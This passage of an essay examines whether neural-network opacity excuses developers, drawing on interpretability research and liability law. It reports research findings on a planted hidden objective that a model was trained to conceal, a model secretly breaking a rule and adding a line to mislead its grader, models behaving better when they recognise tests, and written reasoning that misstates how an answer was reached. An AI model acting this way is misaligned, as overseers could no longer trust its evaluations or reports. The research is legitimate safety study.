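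1. They listed the features that were active and sorted them by hand into groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".
2. They calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one, and dropped the weak connections. The "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was partly using a shortcut.
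3. They altered the features inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with the "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The third step matters most because the second step traces only the imitation, which might not work the way Claude does. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels before they altered anything, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results.

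This experiment refutes the claim that nobody can ever say why a large network gave a particular output. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The diagrams also simplify heavily, as one would expect from Søgaard's trade-off between brevity and faithfulness.

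### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

Features can have clear labels and still leave out much of the information a model uses. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind tested the features on a practical task, detecting users' harmful intentions. They compared them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights are fit to labeled examples. The probe did almost perfectly, even on jailbreaks unlike its training prompts. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Those that used about 20 fit the training examples well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that adding autoencoder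 features to the usual methods brought no consistent improvement across 113 datasets, even when examples were scarce or badly labeled.

After these results, the DeepMind team made autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring whether the work helped.

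The results count against one tool, not against reading networks in general, since the probe that outperformed it also reads activations. But a probe doesn't explain what it detects. A developer can use one to learn that a request is probably harmful, but not how the model will respond to it or why. She may gain a good deal of control while the network remains nearly as opaque as before.

### Searching for a planted objective

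Auditing a model is harder than tracing its answer to a question about Dallas, because an auditor usually does not know what there is to find. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective that the researchers had planted in a model.

The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One supposed bias was that graders gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting most of the biases. The model also began to exploit the others, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from graders. Further training taught it not to admit this when asked.

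Four teams had up to three days to find a model's hidden objective. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

The experiment gives some reason to think access matters, though a single failure can't show how much. The teams also knew there was something to find, an advantage real auditors lack. And the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. A real developer might have no such documents, either because the harmful objective arose from ordinary rewards or because the few relevant examples were lost among billions of others.

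Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with their tracing method. They found a feature for the graders' biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversational format, it was active in only one. When they suppressed features of this kind, the chance that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem fell from about 48% to about 12%. In a conversation about law schools, the model had almost always urged the user to vote or to call the police if she saw a crime. After suppression, it did so in 6% of 50 samples.

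The objective only partly explained why the model suggested chocolate, even though the researchers had planted that behavior. Most of the influence came from a separate tendency to suggest chocolate whenever the subject was food. The researchers also knew the objective before they started, and they had trained their tool on text that included the fictional documents. Their result shows that the mechanism behind a known objective can be found, but an auditor would also need to find objectives that are not known in advance.

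### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method that needs less interpretation by hand. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English, and the second tries to recover the activations from that English. Training rewards the pair when the recovered list is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

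To check that the text was related to the model's behavior, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned the edited text back into activations, and added the resulting difference to the model's own activations. The model then dropped "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time.

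Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a new version of the auditing experiment, with AI auditors and without the revealing training data. The auditors found the planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditors still failed about seven times out of eight. If ten audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time:

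1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75

The developer would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would have to work out which to believe. The audits would probably not be independent, since whatever misled one auditor would tend to mislead the others.

The tool also produces false statements. In the rabbit example, the text included a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the same passage. They could check this only for statements about the input, which can be compared with the original. Statements about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, so the researchers try to confirm them by other means. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long record.

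Anthropic nevertheless used it before releasing two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one record from Mythos Preview's training, the model used a macro although the instructions forbade macros, then added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention this, but the translated activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way of misleading that grader. A developer who reads this before release learns of a kind of misbehavior in time to act on it, even though she cannot predict when it will recur.

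### Models that recognize a test

Developers still learn most of what they know about a model by watching what it does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. These methods don't require anyone to understand the network. A test also measures how often a behavior occurs, which a traced diagram of the network does not. The main weakness of testing is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

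One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but its translated activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." According to Anthropic, the tool found signs of unstated suspicion in 16% of runs of a test about destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

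The low figure for real conversations makes it unlikely that the tool was flagging conversations indiscriminately. The researchers sampled 50 points in each conversation and counted the conversation as flagged if any point showed awareness of being tested. If each point had an independent false alarm rate of one in 5,000, about 1% of ordinary conversations would have been flagged by accident, so the true rate per point in ordinary conversations can hardly be higher. It might be higher in tests, because their text looks more like what the tool is meant to detect. The tool also flagged two of 50 separate coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and in both the staff were designing evaluations.

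Whether a model recognizes a test matters only if this changes what it does. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with noticing a test. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing that it was being tested.

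How badly this distorts a forecast depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of cases that it takes to be real and never in those that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 16% of the tests at random, the developer will measure a rate of

0.84 × 10% = 8.4%

which is close enough for most purposes. But a scenario built to tempt a model into blackmail is probably easier to recognize than a routine one. If the model recognizes every scenario in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, the developer will measure zero.

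In Anthropic's break-ins earlier in 2026, the models made the opposite mistake and took real computers for part of an exercise. In both cases, the test results were unreliable because the developer did not know what the model was treating as real. Interpretability can help, even if it explains little of the network, by revealing signs that a model recognized a test. A developer who finds many such signs needs a better test, while finding none gives her more reason to trust the rate she measured.

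### Reading what models write

Developers have also relied on an easier method, which is to read the reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many models write out before they answer. Either a person or another model can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a promising but imperfect way to catch an intention to misbehave, and warned that it might not last.

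The steps a model writes out need not be the ones that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a model was given a suggested answer to a problem, worked backward from it, and made up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. Someone reading only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening and that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to some causes. Base models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can solve more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling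 what its reasoning shows.

### Explaining a harm and predicting one

Suppose the developer of the clinic's spam filter investigates after the patient's death. Her engineers trace the quarantined message and find that the filter combined a feature for drug advertisements with one for urgent appeals. When they replace "tablets" with "exercises", the filter delivers the message. The family now has an answer to why nobody read it.

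This explanation could be true and well tested even if nobody could have foreseen the death. The engineers knew which message to trace because the patient had died. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to make sense of one traced prompt of a few dozen words. If the clinic receives 200,000 wanted messages a year and each takes two hours, tracing them all would take 400,000 hours, the full-time work of about 200 people. At the 2025 success rate, three-quarters of the traces would explain nothing.

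The two kinds of knowledge matter for different senses of responsibility. An explanation afterward helps people answer for what happened, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call moral accountability. It also narrows two of the gaps that Lang and colleagues found in black-box medicine, because the radiologist could say why the machine was wrong and the developer would know what to correct. But blame depends on what people knew, or should have known, when they acted, so an explanation that nobody could have had at the time does not show that they met the knowledge condition.

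Investigators may still discover facts that someone could have checked earlier. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to people who had written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translated activations contained references to Russian well before the reply began, as though the model had inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. They suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while the responses stayed in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. A simple program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its response would have caught this without interpretability. If the fault had hurt somebody, the explanation would have traced the harm to a person's oversight, when it had at first seemed to be only the model behaving strangely.

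An explanation can also show what kind of failure occurred. In a test before release, Opus 4.6 used a calculating tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its translated activations contained references to deception, but only when it gave the answer. Using a separate trace, the researchers found that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's. They concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A user who lost money through such a reply would want to know this, though the explanation would not have warned her.

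UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts both watching agents while they work and understanding incidents afterward as part of oversight. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks toward nearer-term safety work, including forensic investigation of unwanted behavior. This shift should help victims who want answers, but it offers less to anyone who hoped that interpretability would soon let developers foresee every harm.

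The explanation that the first patient's family gets after the harm, though, also helps the developer foresee harm to later patients. Once the engineers know about the two features, they can search old mail for messages that activate both and estimate how often the filter will make the same mistake.

For discrimination, knowing a model's internal reasons can matter more directly. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applicants whose names suggested different races and genders. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. This bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. The researchers then removed the directions for race and gender from the models' activations, and the differences fell below 2.5 points. They could foresee the bias from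 an ordinary comparison of outcomes, and reading the network gave them a way to control it. Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' example, would have benefited from both.

### A backlog, or a race that the tools are losing?

Whether the opacity premise survives depends on how fast interpretability improves compared with the networks. Optimists expect further research to make networks understandable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had a clear meaning, but 99% to 100% of them did in a version with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. If he is right, much of the supposed opacity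 of networks came from flaws that engineers have since removed for other reasons.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the network will do, just as a reader can know every word in a contract and still miss what two clauses imply together.

Pessimists think the tools will stop working as models become more capable. In May 2026 UK AISI judged that existing oversight largely works on today's systems. But this oversight depends on properties later systems may lack, such as reasoning in text and internal representations that people can interpret, and the institute identified more than 20 ways it could degrade. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

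So far, the evidence for this view is stronger for written reasoning than for activations. A model that stops writing down its steps still has to carry them out internally, where researchers may be able to find them. Results from the translation tool are weak evidence for the optimists. The tool recovered the activations of Opus 4.6 less accurately than those of two smaller models, but its explanations of Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests. The three versions had different amounts of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

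Repeating the same measurements on each new generation of models would provide better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues could explain about a quarter of their prompts on a small model from 2024. If the same effort explained half on a current model, that would favor the backlog view, and if it explained a tenth, that would favor the pessimists. Stronger evidence would come from blind audits, in which researchers planted an objective in each new model and recorded how often auditors found it without the training data. The most direct evidence would be forecasts, in which a team that had studied only a network's insides wrote down how it would fail before anybody tested it. If such forecasts regularly beat those of people who had seen only the model's past behavior, opacity would be becoming less important to the knowledge condition.

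Both sides are arguing about practical limits, and neither has shown that some fact about a network must stay hidden from every possible tool. *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) adds a time requirement, describing opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the person who has to decide. By this standard, a network that an investigator could understand in a month may still be opaque to a nurse who has a minute. Schliesser leaves open whether such opacity comes from physical reality or from a cost-benefit judgment. If it comes from a judgment, somebody decided that understanding the system was not worthwhile and can be asked to defend that decision.

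### When not looking becomes negligence

Better tools change what a developer should have known, even if she never uses them. She could not be blamed for failing to translate a model's activations into sentences before anyone knew how. In May 2026 Anthropic published code for doing this, along with ready-made versions for several open models. A company that now releases a powerful agent without examining its internals needs a reason, such as the cost or evidence that other tests would find the same problems.

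Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that whether a system's harms are foreseeable depends largely on its creators' diligence, and that technical research increasingly helps to establish whether they knew or should have known about those harms. She adds that the people best placed to foresee harm, given time and money, currently have the least incentive to try. Developers may even prefer not to look, since whatever they find could later count against them. Deliberately avoiding the knowledge should not excuse them, as with other forms of culpable ignorance.

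Whoever has a model's parameters has the strongest duty to check it for hidden behavior. The auditing team that could only send messages to the model failed, and a clinic that rents a model has the same limited access. The clinic can ask the developer for audit results and choose a supplier that provides them, but it can't do the audit itself.

A weak tool supports only a limited charge of negligence. Suppose a developer skips an audit that has a 13% chance of finding a hidden objective, and the objective later causes harm. She was careless if the audit was cheap and the stakes were high, but the harm would probably have happened anyway. This defense weakens as the tools improve. If the audit had a 90% chance of finding the objective, running it would very likely have prevented the harm.

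Developers also influence how readable their models are. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked them to consider how their design decisions would affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has since identified some of the changes that reduce it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not sacrifice monitoring to gain new capabilities. A company that adopts such a change to improve performance has deliberately worsened its own knowledge. This is a "benighting act", a term Lang and colleagues borrow from Holly Smith. The company may have good reasons, but it can't treat the resulting opacity as something that merely happened to it.

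## How courts, statutes and surveyed people treat unpredictable AI behavior

Long before deep networks existed, judges had to decide how precisely a harm must be foreseeable for someone to be liable. In common-law countries, a careless person is usually liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen.

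### The kind of harm and its exact course

In Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad (1928), two railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded on the tracks. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel, but that nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to a woman standing so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought everyone owes care to the world at large, and that judges stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice.

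The Wagon Mound case was about which harms a careless person must have in mind, rather than which victims, as in Palsgraf. In 1951 the crew of the Wagon Mound carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and two days later hot metal set it alight. The trial judge found that nobody on the ship could have been expected to know that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire because it could have foreseen only that the oil would foul the wharf, not that the wharf would burn.

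Two British decisions from the next few years show how much the outcome depends on how judges describe the harm. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the vapor exploded and burned him. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten cyanide, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. He lost because the chemical reaction that caused the eruption was not foreseeable, although a splash was. Both victims would have won if the judges had described the harms only as "burns", and both would have lost if the judges had included the cause.

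A developer's lawyer can also choose how broadly to describe the harm. The developer of the clinic's spam filter foresaw that it would produce some wrong outputs, because she had measured the rate, but nobody could have foreseen this particular wrong output about these tablets on this day. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* gives a hypothetical case in which a man worried about his privacy knocks a delivery drone out of the sky with a baseball, and the drone hits a child. Its maker could certainly have foreseen that drones sometimes fall on people, even though it could hardly have foreseen the baseball.

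The choice isn't arbitrary. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) quotes a passage from Dan Dobbs's torts textbook, which describes foreseeability as shorthand for the idea that the harm must be of the kind the defendant should have avoided by acting more carefully. So the first question is what would have made the conduct careless. Releasing a medical mail filter without enough testing is careless mainly because the filter might lose urgent messages, and that is what happened to the patient.

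A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued separately, with different evidence about what the engineer of the ship that caused the spill should have known. In 1966 the Privy Council decided that he should have recognized a slight risk of fire and acted on it, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing. Søgaard and Stamatiou count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability, so they would have had to excuse the engineer.

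### Bathaee on black boxes

Bathaee argues that many of the tests American courts use do not work for deep networks, because they depend on evidence about what people intended and could foresee. Some laws forbid trying to bring about a result, such as a manipulated market price, but a trader may not know what his software will do. Other laws require a court to examine the reasons for a decision, which a black box cannot supply. Still others require a plaintiff to show a certain intent before the case can proceed.

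His best example, from the third group, is a judge who relies on software that recommends prison sentences and has learned from racially biased decisions. A defendant can show that the recommendations are harsher for one race. But under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Washington v. Davis, a constitutional claim of discrimination also requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. The judge has no such purpose, and software doesn't have purposes. The test therefore protects whoever uses the software, even if the software's effects are plainly unequal.

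The Singapore courts have dealt with a simpler problem. In 2017 a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program owned by the company B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. The courts asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. Because the program followed fixed rules, the judges didn't have to decide whose knowledge would count if a program had learned its behavior from data.

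Bathaee argues that if even a network's creator cannot foresee its decisions, a reasonable person cannot either, so nobody's conduct is the legal cause of the harm. Bathaee also argues that causation can be hard to prove. Suppose an investor's software buys shares in a company that has lied about its research. To win a fraud case, the investor normally has to show that he relied on the lie, but he may be unable to tell whether the lie affected the software's choice. An expert could test this by running the software again without the false figures, but only if the investor kept a copy of it.

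The first claim conflicts with the rule in Dobbs's textbook that the creator needs to foresee only the kind of harm. Bathaee himself later proposes a test that courts can apply when a black box runs without supervision. They would consider the possible effects of deploying something nobody understands, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular injury.

The second claim is sound, but it describes a failure of proof. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares such failures to stepping in chewing gum on the street, where somebody is to blame for dropping it but you will never find out who. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is to blame. The legal scholar Huberman thinks that some harms caused by learning machines may really not be traceable to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black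 Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that calling AI "unpredictable" can mislead people judging whether liability law needs reform. She thinks the main difficulty is that so many people's actions lie between the design of a system and the harm.

Bathaee also opposes making strict liability the general rule for AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. He argues that this makes sense only if developers can predict the harm, because otherwise they can't prevent it or buy the right amount of insurance. He also argues that it would drive out small firms. But an insurer needs to know only how often harm occurs and what it costs. A developer who expects her chatbot to do harm 100 times a day can insure against that without knowing who the victims will be. The objection is stronger for a new system with no record of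 how often it causes harm or how much that harm costs.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale in place of strict liability. When a person supervises a transparent system, the usual tests apply. When a person supervises a black box, courts should ask whether relying on it was justified. When a black box runs on its own, deploying it may be enough to show a lack of reasonable care. If the setting is also dangerous, as in surgery, whoever deployed it should be liable regardless of fault, as an employer is for an employee's mistakes. Opacity therefore counts against whoever chose to use the machine, whereas Matthias treated it as a reason to excuse people.

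### Rane's presumptions

Rane agrees that ordinary people cannot foresee what AI systems will do. Nobody would expect a person in charge of a vending machine to stock it with cubes of tungsten, as Anthropic's Claude did in an experiment. But developers could learn a good deal about such tendencies by testing, so she puts the burden on them. To give them a reason to investigate and publish what they find, Rane proposes that regulators and courts start from three presumptions:

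1. People will credit AI systems with human-like understanding, so developers must plan for this mistake.
2. An AI system's behavior is less predictable than a person's.
3. Nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people.

Developers could rebut the second and third by publishing detailed tests, having outsiders test the system on a representative sample of its real uses, and letting others check the data and code. They would need a new review before anyone used the system for a different purpose. Rane compares this to the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a court infer negligence from certain accidents when the defendant controlled whatever caused them.

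One of her examples is the Uber crash in Tempe. She writes that its precise cause remains unclear, because the car may have failed to recognize jaywalkers in general or only some of them, such as those with red hair. But federal investigators had traced the crash to the engineers' design choices and to poor supervision of the driver, so nobody needed a presumption to find fault.

Rane gives a better example, a hiring tool that has learned to reject student athletes. Applicants could not discover this from their own rejections, but the developer could by comparing thousands of applications. A presumption that the tool is erratic would give the developer a reason to make that comparison. Rejected athletes still could not sue, as Rane concedes, because no law forbids discrimination against athletes.

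The third presumption is harder to apply. Waymo could probably rebut it with its overall crash record, but that record is weak evidence about construction zones, so a court would have to consider each hazard separately. If a company could not produce the evidence, the job would be left to people under the presumption, and they may do it worse.

Rane expects companies to publish bad test results because a warned public would share responsibility for later accidents. But companies also have an incentive not to publish, since bad results can be used against them. Presumption 2 counters this by putting silent companies at a disadvantage too, though it will work only if judges give real credit for honestly reporting bad results. A warning also does little to make bystanders share responsibility, because a pedestrian who has read that a certain car handles jaywalkers badly has not agreed to be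 hit by it.

Rane overstates how secretive the largest developers are. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish tests of how their models go wrong, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 includes such tests. Her criticism better fits companies that sell hiring tools and medical software, which often publish nothing comparable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment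 and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. It gave no warning of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, rather than arguing that Autopilot was unpredictable. McGee admitted knowing it was his job to watch the road, and he had overridden the system's speed limit by pressing the accelerator. Tesla also claimed that no driver-assistance system of this type could have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*.

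Tesla's own manual and records would have made it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the crash. The manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane county road. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The company could foresee from these records, without understanding any neural network, that inattentive drivers would rely on Autopilot too much.

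Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the claims but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that, in Bloom's view, McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, writing that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

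In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was still pending after July 9, when several groups filed briefs supporting the company, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

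A company can owe compensation for a defective product without having been careless, but juries award punitive damages for conduct they think deserves punishment. Much of the argument on appeal is about the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the whole judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive award to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

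### Lawsuits over chatbots

An early case came close to testing Matthias's conclusion directly. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he claimed the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

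The suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI concern far worse harms. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company mainly argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and she accepted that the complaint described a foreseeable risk the company had created by releasing the app. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before any jury heard the evidence.

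Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI pleaded unforeseeability about the boy's behavior, not the model's, and attributed the death partly to his "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse. OpenAI said he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This was an opening plea, so it doesn't show whether a court would accept these arguments.

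The plea seems weak if the harm is described as "a suicidal teenager confides in a chatbot and it makes things worse". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. It published the figure after Raine's death, so the figure doesn't prove what the company knew before, but people in distress had been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s. The plea is stronger if the description includes everything Raine did to get around the safeguards.

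The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm while the conversations were going on. If so, the company had more than a statistical forecast of harm, because its software had identified a particular user in danger. Yet nobody had arranged for the flags to stop the conversation or bring in a person.

None of these companies won by arguing that its AI was too unpredictable for anyone to be responsible. But these few cases are a poor sample, because companies tend to settle when they expect to lose, and a victim who cannot afford an expert may never sue.

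### European liability without fault

In the European Union, a victim can often claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer must pay if a defective product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When courts decide whether it does, they must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after sale.

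A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that are still under its control. This rule treats a learning machine quite differently from the way Matthias did.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be very hard with an opaque network. The directive makes this easier in two ways. First, a victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that what is presumed is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. If the clinic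 and its spam filter were in Europe, the patient's family would not have to explain how the filter scored her message. They would still have to persuade a court that the filter was probably defective, and one wrong decision among thousands might not be enough to show that.

Under the defense closest to the responsibility gap argument, a company does not have to pay if nobody could have discovered the defect while the company controlled the product. This depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, not on what the company itself knew. Member states may restrict the defense.

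A v National Blood Authority (2001), an English case under the previous directive, shows how narrow the defense can be. The case concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the relevant period they could not tell which bags were infected. The authority argued that it could not have discovered the defect in any particular bag. Mr Justice Burton rejected this, ruling that the defense is unavailable once the risk is known, even if nobody can identify the dangerous items. On his reading, a developer who knows that her chatbot gives one harmful answer in a million queries could not rely on the defense by arguing that she couldn't tell which answer would be harmful.

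The defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it might protect a company whose model did something no researcher had yet seen. Emergent misalignment before 2025 is a possible example, though simple tests of the finished model would probably have revealed it.

A judgment against a manufacturer under the directive is little evidence of blame, because a manufacturer can lose even if it took every reasonable precaution. When a court rejects the defense about the state of knowledge, it decides only that the best science of the time could have revealed the defect. It may be unfair to expect that level of knowledge from a small company's engineers.

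A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have dealt more directly with fault. It would have helped victims who had to prove carelessness by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the carelessness had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law therefore still governs many claims against deployers, such as one against the clinic for leaving its quarantine folder unchecked. It also governs discrimination claims, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

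### Whom do people blame?

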